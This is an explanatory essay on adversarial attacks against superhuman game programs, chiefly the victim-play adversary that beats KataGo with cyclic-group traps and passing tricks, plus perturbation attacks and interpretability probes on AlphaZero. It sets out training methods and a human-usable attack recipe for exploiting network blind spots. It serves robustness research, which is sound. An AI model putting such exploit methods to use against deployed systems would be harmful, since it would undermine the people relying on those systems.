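# Whether understanding a superhuman game AI helps find and fix its blind spots

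## How superhuman game programs work and what it means to understand one

KataGo and Leela Chess Zero are free, open-source programs that play Go and chess, respectively, better than any human. Each combines a neural network, trained mostly on games the program played against itself, with a search through possible continuations. Most of their judgement of a position comes from that training, and nobody can work it out just by looking at the millions of numbers that make up the network. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to human novices. Other researchers study the insides of such networks, which is called interpretability. One hope is that this work will help researchers find such faults before an opponent does, or at least help fix them. Board games are a good place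 to test this because the rules are exact, every game has a result, and anyone can download the networks.

### The rules of Go

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones from the board.

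A group survives by keeping liberties that the opponent cannot fill, usually by enclosing empty space, called an eye. An enemy stone placed in a one-point eye has no liberties, so the move works only if it fills the group's last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is called alive, meaning it cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once. A group that cannot make two eyes, or connect to another group that has them, is usually dead. Its stones may stay on the board until the end, but the opponent can capture them whenever that is worth the moves. When two groups without eyes surround each other, each side races to capture the other's group first, and in simple cases counting liberties shows who will win.

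Most groups of stones branch like a tree, but a cyclic group forms a closed loop around other stones. The same rules apply to it as to any other group. It has as many liberties as there are empty points next to it, and it is captured when they are all filled. Such loops are rare in ordinary games.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules of John Tromp and Bill Taylor, set out in *The game of Go*, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that connects only to their own colour. White usually gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo's games are scored automatically without this step, so a dead stone left in enemy territory can stop the empty points around it from counting. A player who passes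 too early can therefore lose a game that two humans would have agreed was won. Wang and colleagues ran their matches under a slightly modified form of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo had often played under in training.

### How the programs choose a move

Both programs follow the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied it to chess and shogi, a related Japanese game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still treats it as surprising that one architecture could handle chess, shogi and Go.

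The neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy network gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value network estimates who is likely to win, though the two share most of their layers. In KataGo's convolutional design, each layer stores its intermediate results, called activations, in board-shaped grids called channels, with one number for each point on the board. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels. Each convolution combines numbers from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board, except through some shortcuts that pool information over the whole board. Recent versions of Leela Chess Zero instead use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which lets information pass directly between any two squares. One such version won a cup of the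 Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between chess programs.

The networks start out random, and the program plays games against itself. Training then adjusts the policy network towards the moves the search chose, and the value network towards the actual winner. The improved networks make the search stronger, which provides better targets for the next round of training.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, described a refinement to self-play training in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). The value network benefits from many quick games because each game gives it only one result to learn from, while the policy network learns best from deep searches. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and kept only the deeply searched turns as training data. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on about 57 million self-play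 games.

Nearly all of that experience consists of positions reached in play between copies of the same program. Wu knew this was a limitation, so he starts about 14% of KataGo's self-play games from custom positions that seldom come up otherwise. He also gave the network some hand-made inputs, including liberty counts. But these measures cover only the gaps somebody has thought of.

At play time the program does not simply take the policy network's favourite. It grows a tree of continuations from the current position, adding one position at a time, and the number of positions it examines before moving is its number of visits. One visit means no search at all. To decide where to look next, the search walks down the tree from the current position. At each position $x$ where the program itself is to move, it picks the move $c$ with the highest score

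$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the value network's estimates over all positions examined so far after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $S$ counts the positions examined in a branch, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The left-hand term favours moves that have looked good so far. The right-hand term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates as probable but the search has examined little, and it shrinks as the search examines the move more. At the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that looks worst for the program, with a similar bonus. When the visits run out, the program generally plays the move it examined most.

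A made-up example shows how much the search depends on the network. Suppose the policy network gives a natural-looking move a probability of 0.9 and the one move that saves the game 0.01, while the natural move keeps averaging a value of 0.95 and the search provisionally values the unexamined move at 0.75. If $\alpha$ is 1 and nearly all visits go to the natural move, the search first tries the saving move only after about 570 visits. If the value network is also wrong about what follows, the search has to go deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly, which in the worst case means the capture itself. More visits therefore help, but they help least when the policy and value outputs are both wrong.

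This dependence is the drawback of searching fewer positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional chess program it played against, examined 70 million.

### What "superhuman" means at a given number of visits

The strength of such a program depends on how much it searches. Wang and colleagues rated the KataGo network they attacked, the strongest of mid-2022, on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven. Without search, its rating was roughly 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 visits per move it reached about 3063, inside the world's top 500. Past 128 visits it was superhuman, and at 512 its rating of about 4500 was more than 600 points above the best human's. Newer networks need less search to become superhuman. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues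 (2024) rated KataGo's network of December 2023 at 3951 with only 64 visits, compared with 3877 for the highest rating any human had reached. At the extreme, a search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's ratings at these settings come from a chain of comparisons rather than from games against humans at each setting. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo proved slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and later KataGo networks played earlier ones. This method assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. The assumption seems to hold well enough for ordinary opponents, since the rankings of no-search KataGo bots on a public Go server roughly agree with the estimate for play without search. But "superhuman" here describes only results against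 players who are trying to play good Go.

### Blind spots and ordinary mistakes

Even the best programs are far from perfect play, and some of their errors are large, so an error alone is not very interesting. A blind spot is a class of positions that a strong program misjudges badly but a much weaker player handles correctly.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that lures KataGo into forming a cyclic group and then captures that group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any professional. The same adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, also beat it. The telltale sign of the blind spot is that these results are circular, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

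The last part matters because a team could also beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program, but it would have found only a better way to train. Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack.

The line between a blind spot and an ordinary mistake is somewhat blurry. A program that Tseng and colleagues trained lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Li exploited a real gap, but this looks like an ordinary mistake because it took a professional to do it. Misreading ladders is much closer to a blind spot. A ladder is a chase across the board in which each side has essentially one sensible move at a time. It is often the first tactic a beginner learns, yet Go programs have misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. Still, nobody had turned this weakness into a reliable way of winning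 the way Wang and colleagues did with cyclic groups.

Tseng and colleagues offer a standard close to having no blind spots. They call a program human-robust if there is no point at which a human of ordinary skill could take over its decisions and, without hindsight, do substantially better, consistently and on purpose. The definition requires purpose because beginners can do better by accident. Some rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can spoil a trap they never saw.

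Exploitability, a broader measure, is how much worse a player does against its best possible opponent than perfect play would. Nobody can compute it for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible states, but any adversary that beats a program gives a lower bound. Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a program is to beat. With a half-point in the komi, every game is a win or a loss, so a program that only a flawless opponent could reliably beat may score as badly as one that loses to a beginner. KataGo could therefore have no blind spots left and still be highly exploitable.

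### Three kinds of understanding

People may mean different things when they say they understand why a program loses, such as one that keeps losing large groups because it overrates their safety.

One way to understand a program is to describe how it loses: which shapes the opponent sets up, in what order, and when the program's estimate of its chances collapses. This requires only game records and can be very useful. A Go expert on the research team, for example, learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it to beat KataGo without computer help. However, such a description does not explain what goes wrong in the network.

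Another kind of understanding is knowing which concepts the activations encode. The standard tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen concept, such as the number of liberties a group has, from the activations at some layer. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, KataGo's input already includes liberty counts, so a probe on an early layer would very likely find them even if the layers that evaluate a group's safety don't use them.

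A mechanistic explanation goes further and gives the steps by which the network gets from the board to its answer. Researchers test such an explanation by changing chosen activations while the network runs, which is called steering, and checking whether the output moves as the explanation predicts. For example, if a set of channels carries the judgement that a group is safe, overwriting those channels with their values from a position where the group is in danger should lower the program's confidence.

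Wang and colleagues compared activations on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed loop of stones and one with the loop broken, and found a few channels in a late layer that differed strongly. This work falls between probing and a mechanistic explanation. It identifies channels to investigate, but the researchers did not alter them to see what would happen, and they say the root of the problem may lie elsewhere.

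Even a complete account of the network would explain the program's play only at one visit, when it evaluates just the current position. With search on, the move depends on hundreds or thousands of evaluations and on the rule for choosing which positions to evaluate.

### What each step of the work requires

Finding a weakness, explaining it, repairing it and testing the repair require different work, and succeeding at one step does not guarantee success at the next.

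Understanding deserves credit for predicting a weakness only if the prediction comes before the attack and names the kind of position. Wang and colleagues assumed before they began that KataGo had weaknesses, because optimal play in Go is out of reach, but that assumption was too general to lead anyone to cyclic groups. A description of how the program loses cannot provide such a prediction, because it can only be written after the losses. The prediction has to come from studying the network's internals or from a good guess by someone who knows the game.

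An explanation has to pass a test that it could have failed. If certain channels cause a misjudgement, for example, restoring them to normal should reduce or remove it, and researchers can check whether it does. A claim that can be tested this way is more useful than an after-the-fact explanation based on some unusual activation in a lost position, which is easy to produce.

Repair is the step where understanding a program has its strongest alternative, because adversarial training, which adds lost games or positions to the training data, doesn't require knowing why the program lost them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack, meaning one trained before the defence existed, takes few resources. A repair also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are trained or retrained against the defended program. To be useful here, understanding should lead to repairs that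 resist adaptive attacks better than plain retraining does, or equally well with fewer resources.

A guarantee against attacks must cover attacks that nobody has tried. Failed attacks can't provide one, however many there are, because each shows only that one method found nothing with the resources it had. There are too many possible positions to check them all, so a guarantee has to rest on an argument about how the program computes its moves. That argument must hold for every position in a stated class and cover the search as well as the network. Attacking and retraining the program cannot supply such an argument, and a description of past losses or a list of concepts found by probes would not be enough either.

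## Finding a weakness by training an opponent

Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness to cyclic groups by training a second program to beat it. They used KataGo's own training method with a few changes. The training first produced a cruder attack, which wins by getting KataGo to pass too early, and later produced the cyclic attack.

### How the training works

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play against KataGo, whose network they froze so that it could not learn from its losses. They call this victim-play. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but the attack did not use the network's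 weights, the numbers set by training.

The biggest change is to the search. In self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own network. That works badly for an attacker, since a trap that fails against the right reply looks like a mistake. So at each position $x$ where KataGo is to move, the adversary's search draws the reply at random from KataGo's policy network:

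$$c \sim \pi^{v}(x)$$

Here $\pi^{v}(x)$ is the probability distribution that KataGo's policy network gives over possible moves, and $c$ is the move the search follows. On its own turns, the adversary chooses which moves to explore using the same kind of score as an ordinary search, computed with its own policy and value networks. When it averages position values, it leaves out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

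Suppose a trap fails only if KataGo connects two of its groups, and KataGo's policy network gives the connecting move a probability of 0.02. An ordinary search that had found this move would keep returning to it and would score the trap as a losing idea. The adversary's search follows the move only about one time in fifty, so it gives the trap a high score, which is accurate when KataGo plays without search.

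This method underestimates KataGo when KataGo uses search. The researchers also built a more accurate version that runs a full KataGo search at every KataGo turn in the adversary's tree. This multiplies the compute needed by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they trained with the simpler version and kept the more accurate one for tests.

The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation. It started with random weights, because starting from a copy of KataGo would have required access to KataGo's weights and might have produced a better Go player instead of one that looks for weaknesses. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, so the results give it little to learn from. KataGo's training code helps by also training the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point at the end of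 the game, which it can learn from losses as well as from wins.

The researchers also trained the adversary against progressively stronger opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against a weak early network and move to the next once it was winning more than half its games. For the cyclic attack, it played eleven networks in turn, all without search. The researchers then increased the strongest network's search in stages, from 2 visits to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before each increase.

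### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on a single V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. This was 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays terrible Go. It takes one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo appears to be far ahead and passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The automatic scoring gives the adversary its corner but doesn't count KataGo's large areas, because the adversary's stray stones are still in them.

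In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged the positions because such games look nothing like its self-play.

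Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that the adversary would lose if the players removed dead stones first, as humans do. Wang and colleagues reply that they had set KataGo to play by the automatic scoring it had trained with, and had switched off its options for human-style passing. So KataGo did fail at the game it was playing, though few Go players would worry about this failure.

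The attack also weakens quickly as KataGo searches more. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard attack, and at 32 or more visits the adversary could not exploit it. A version of the attack that simulates KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

The researchers then patched KataGo by hand so that it could not pass while it still had a legal move outside territory that was already completely safe. The patched program was about as strong as the original and won all 1,600 games against the passing adversary. But the patch created a new weakness. When two groups are in a deadlock called seki, whoever moves first loses stones. The right move is then to pass, which the patched KataGo often can't do. A different adversary, which started from the weights of an early KataGo network, learned to set up these deadlocks.

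### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched program, again from a random network, produced the cyclic adversary. The patch mattered only for finding the attack, which works just as well on the original KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
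| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 72% |

Finding this attack took far more computation, about 2,223 V100-days, or 14% as much as KataGo's own training. Much of it went to the last stages of the curriculum, where KataGo's side of each game needs a lot of search. A version of the adversary from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6% as much computation as KataGo's training, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total.

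The team did not program the adversary to look for loops. Their Go expert reviewed games from different stages of training and found that the adversary's strategy had changed several times. Early on, it won through captures in which he could see no pattern. By about 220 million training steps, it was getting KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by loose stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo would often fill one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, then lose the whole group on the next move. Most of those groups were not cyclic, and the strategy almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

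Cyclic groups became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million training steps. It still did poorly against opponents that used search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set up the capture further in advance.

A weak early KataGo network resisted the later attacks better than the strong ones. According to the expert, it didn't detect the danger either, but when far ahead it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

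The adversary also learned to play on smaller boards, but it won only on those 12×12 and larger. It builds the cyclic structure at these same sizes, which is good evidence that its wins depend on the loop and not on a more general weakness in its opponent.

### How one game went

In one of the games the expert analysed in detail, the patched KataGo played Black against the adversary, with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary played poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was over 90% before move 10. Black would also have had a large advantage in a serious match between humans.

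At move 20 the adversary began a small group that any player would normally count as dead. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. This may have helped later, because the researchers suspect that KataGo is more likely to ignore moves where it is already strong.

From move 74 the adversary began using the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, while leading KataGo to build a chain that looped round and joined itself. As late as move 189, KataGo had simple moves that would have saved the chain and won the game by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo missed them all, and after that the chain could not escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

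In these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

The adversary sometimes sets up a cyclic group but fails to capture it. The expert examined ten games that the adversary lost to the patched program, and in every one it had set up a cyclic group or was one stone short of doing so. In four of them, it could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn with correct play. In at least some cases, it delayed because its search modeled an opponent that would not defend, but KataGo was using search and did defend.

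### How far more search helps

The drop from 97.3% to 72% in the table shows that KataGo loses less often when it searches more. Some of that drop may be due to the adversary, whose model of KataGo becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after blundering from a winning position. When Wang and colleagues gave it the more accurate search in those five positions, it found the winning move in all of them. In two of the five, it needed only ten simulated visits for each KataGo turn. A better adversary would probably have won more often than the table shows.

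To test KataGo's judgement separately, the expert took ten games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then reran KataGo's search from those positions. It chose a correct move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000. More search therefore fixes many of these mistakes, though it takes a large but not unreasonable amount of computation.

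But those ten games came from an older version of the adversary, trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. The finished adversary sets deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself, compared with 6.4 in the older games. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations the search has to consider.

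The hardest test used five positions from random games that the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits. The expert again found KataGo's last chance to win, and this time the team gave it a billion visits to choose a move, about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments. It chose a losing move in all five positions. We can't estimate how often KataGo would lose at that setting from five positions, all from games it lost, but the results make it very unlikely that search alone will fix the weakness on any foreseeable hardware.

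More search didn't help the adversary either. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more may have hurt it. Its strength seems to come from what it has learned about how KataGo plays rather than from reading ahead.

### Other programs and human attackers

An attack trained against one network may learn little beyond how that particular network plays, and this was partly true of the cyclic adversary. With no further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both playing at settings that are probably superhuman. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often got its new opponents' moves wrong. These win rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs.

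Humans were much more successful at using the attack against other programs. The expert won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He then beat the KGS bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, which are placed on the board before play begins. A professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any human or machine.

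His recipe has three steps. First, he builds a small group and lets the program surround it, so that the program's stones form a loop. Second, he surrounds the loop from outside. Third, he makes the capture certain before the program defends, while taking enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had many gaps, but the program neither made its group safe nor captured any of the stones around it, though it could easily have done either.

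Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. These wins are much better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's win rates of 6.1% and 3.5%, because a human attacker can adjust when the program makes an unexpected move, while the adversary's win rates also reflect how closely its technique was fitted to KataGo.

### A similar attack on AlphaZero

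At about the same time, Timbers, Bard and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Alberta developed a very similar method (*Approximate Exploitability*, 2022). They wanted to measure exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. They froze one player, which turns the game into a one-player problem, and trained an opponent to do as well as possible against it. Like Wang and colleagues, they used the frozen player's policy network to predict its moves during search.

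In several small games, the opponents that researchers trained won between about 95% and 99.9% of what a perfect opponent would win against a moderately good strategy. The researchers could calculate the perfect opponent's winnings exactly. The results are reassuring about the method, but nobody can make the same check in Go.

The Go targets were two programs trained by the AlphaZero method, playing with 800 visits. One followed the original method, in which the value network learns to predict the final result. The other, a variant, learned partly from its own estimates 25 moves later. An opponent trained against the 800-visit programs won roughly 20% of games against the original version and 40% against the variant. Yet the variant won about 77% of its games against the original, so a developer who chose between them by a head-to-head match would have picked the program that was easier to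 exploit.

Timbers and colleagues then tried a curriculum that started at one visit and rose in steps to 800, and report that it brought the attacker's win rate to "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing 90% without search and 65% at 800 visits. The attacker won most of its games on either reading, but how impressive that is depends on the target's strength, which is uncertain because the program had never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. *Approximate Exploitability* also doesn't describe how AlphaZero lost, so its results don't establish whether AlphaZero has trouble with cyclic groups.

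### Misleading a program with extra stones

Lan and colleagues searched for positions that a program misjudges, without asking how an opponent would reach them. They took positions from real games and added either one stone or one stone of each colour inside territory that one side already controlled, where the stones make no difference. They used KataGo at 800 visits to judge the results and to check that the new stones had changed the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack on move choice succeeded if the program under test played a good move in the original position but, with the extra stones on the board, chose one that lowered its winning chances by at least 50 points. A matching attack on value estimates succeeded if the extra stones made the program's estimate wrong by at least 50 points.

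A typical game offered about 600,000 altered positions, far too many for the examiner to check. For the value test there is a shortcut. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's value for the original position, and $v(s')$ the tested program's estimate for the altered one. If the estimate is wrong by at least 0.5, and the stones changed the true value by at most 0.1, then

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$$

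The examiner needs to evaluate the original position only once, so the researchers could run the tested program on each altered position and discard the more than 99% that failed this condition.

For each of 19 self-play games by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, the method found at least one position where KataGo without search played a losing move. At 50 visits it still did so for 13 of the 19. In one example, adding two irrelevant stones led KataGo to save four of its own stones when it could have killed a large white group. Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 positions from across the experiments. They quickly recognised the added stones as meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm all the bad moves that programs had made without search, but only 70% of those made with search. By the ratings in Wang and colleagues, KataGo at 50 visits was probably not yet superhuman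 either, whereas the cyclic attack won against it at ten million visits.

Lan and colleagues found a partial cause by changing the inputs to KataGo's network and observing its outputs. The network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and its policy output depends heavily on the last move. When they reordered the moves so that the last one was close to the important fight, the network found the right move. Averaging its output over two orderings cut the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%, and that of the two-stone attack from 100% to 89%.

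Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic because, according to the move history, KataGo chose to play one of the pointless stones. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign. This is a good reason not to call the method a way of beating KataGo, and Lan and colleagues concede that they can't steer a game into the positions they find. The objection matters less when assessing whether the network judges positions soundly, because the misjudgements are real however the stones got there.

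Finding a position that an AI plays badly can be much easier than forcing one in a game. Before the adversary existed, a member of Wang's team had built such a position by hand. Black can always win it by connecting two groups whenever White threatens to separate them, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the time as Black. The position helped to inspire the project, but it doesn't look like one that would come up in a real game.

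### What the attackers needed to know

For the cyclic attack, Wang and colleagues needed KataGo's published networks to play against, its training code to adapt, and a lot of computing time. The adversary's search used only the move probabilities from the network it was attacking. It estimated who was winning with its own value network instead of KataGo's. The team also considered an attack that would train a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves more accurately. That would have required KataGo's weights, but the cyclic attack did not use such a copy.

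The researchers who trained the adversary didn't need to suspect the right weakness beforehand. The adversary was already winning with cyclic groups when they learned that Go programs misjudge them. The human players who copied the attack needed even less, because they worked from game records and had no access to the network's outputs. Neither the researchers nor the players needed to know anything about what KataGo's network computes internally.

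## Whether earlier studies of these networks predicted the weakness

None of the best-known studies of these networks predicted that they would misjudge cyclic groups, and most came too late to do so. Wang and colleagues had only the passing attack when they published the first version of their paper in November 2022, but they had the cyclic attack by mid-December. Of the three interpretability studies described below, only one came out before then, in November 2021, and it was about chess. The closest thing to a prediction came from Go programmers, who knew from experience that programs sometimes miscount the liberties of very large groups.

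### What Go programmers already knew

Wang and colleagues list the known failures of Go programs, drawing largely on discussions with KataGo's developer, David Wu. Some programs misread ladders, which KataGo avoids with the help of a hard-coded ladder input. Programs also miss crucial, unusual moves in very complicated openings such as the Flying Dagger. Wu dealt with this by adding a large collection of variations to KataGo's training. Programs have no special defence against mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. However, in a long game they usually find, by chance, a good move that also breaks the symmetry, so mirror Go beats them only occasionally.

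The entry on liberties comes closest to describing the cyclic attack. Programs occasionally missed that a player could capture a group on the next move, which an intermediate human would have seen easily. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual situations. This description fits a doomed cyclic group quite well, but it omits the loop, which an attacker would need to know about. KataGo also received liberty counts as an input, so its developers had some reason to think they had dealt with the problem.

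Wang and colleagues added this list to their paper in the same revision as the cyclic attack, so they already knew which weakness mattered when they described the older ones. The list also includes cyclic groups. The researchers learned of this weakness only after training the adversary, and they write that nobody knew it could be exploited consistently. Their wording suggests that someone had already seen programs misjudge a cyclic group, but they don't say who or when.

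Practical knowledge of this kind can predict some weaknesses, but only those that someone has already noticed. When Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program, they did not use Wu's hand-made opening positions, and the program misplayed the Flying Dagger against Ryan Li. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers comment that the old weakness seems to have come back. Anyone who knew about Wu's positions could have predicted this.

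A position that Michael Dennis of Wang's team built by hand provides a different kind of evidence. When KataGo plays it against itself, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Black's strategy of answering each threat, though simple, is hard for KataGo because Black must follow it for a long time without a mistake. If White made ten threats and KataGo had a 5% chance of missing each one, it would lose about 40% of its games.

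The position therefore showed that KataGo could lose where a human would easily win. This was a good reason to look for more such failures, but it did not indicate that the next one would involve loops.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game. They defined a concept as any function that computes a number from a position. Many of their concepts came from the chess program Stockfish 8, which has separate scores for features such as king safety and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including ones for forks, pins and pawn structure.

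They drew their positions from 100,000 randomly chosen games in an archive of human chess, and trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. For a concept with a numerical score, the probe is a weighted sum of activations. Training finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}_n+b-c_n\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1+|b|\right)$$

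Here $\mathbf{z}_n$ holds the layer's activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ is the concept's true value in that position. The $\lambda$ term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. This keeps the probe simple, so that it reads off what the network has computed instead of computing the concept itself. The researchers then tested each probe on new positions using $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

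The probes found many concepts in the network. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, a probe could reconstruct Stockfish's overall score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 main layers onwards. Probes for a threat of checkmate by the opponent became more accurate from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search. For some concepts, including the difference in piece counts, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Later layers may have used this information and dropped it, or stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard to find at any layer.

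McGrath and colleagues also examined the most extreme 0.05% of errors made by the probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score, which is the part of their study most relevant to blind spots. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search follows an exchange to its end, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured, but AlphaZero's network does.

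So the errors formed a meaningful class of positions that nobody had named in advance, which is what a search for blind spots needs to find. But this class reflected how Stockfish divides the work between scoring and search, not a mistake by AlphaZero. To find AlphaZero's mistakes this way, the researchers would have had to compare its own evaluations with more reliable ones.

They also said that their probes show only correlation, and that a probe may detect something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself. They considered testing this by changing activations, but worried that doing so would put the network into states that never occur in normal use.

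### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players lack. They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that satisfied

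$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the chosen and rejected lines. If such a direction exists, it may represent something that the chosen line brings about. The researchers also looked for the reverse, in which the chosen line avoids something. In both cases they favoured directions that involve few activations.

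Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. First, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept and checked whether it then chose the right moves in new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games represented it better than activations from human games, which removed 27.1% of those left. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

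Schut and colleagues also used steering to test whether such directions affect play. They added the direction for a known strategic theme to AlphaZero's activations, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the direction influences the choice of move.

Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then each tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The results are anonymous.

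| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The first three had 12 puzzles in each round and the fourth had 16, so the gains were five, three, two and one extra correct answers. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and there was no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The result is encouraging but far from proof that the grandmasters learned new concepts.

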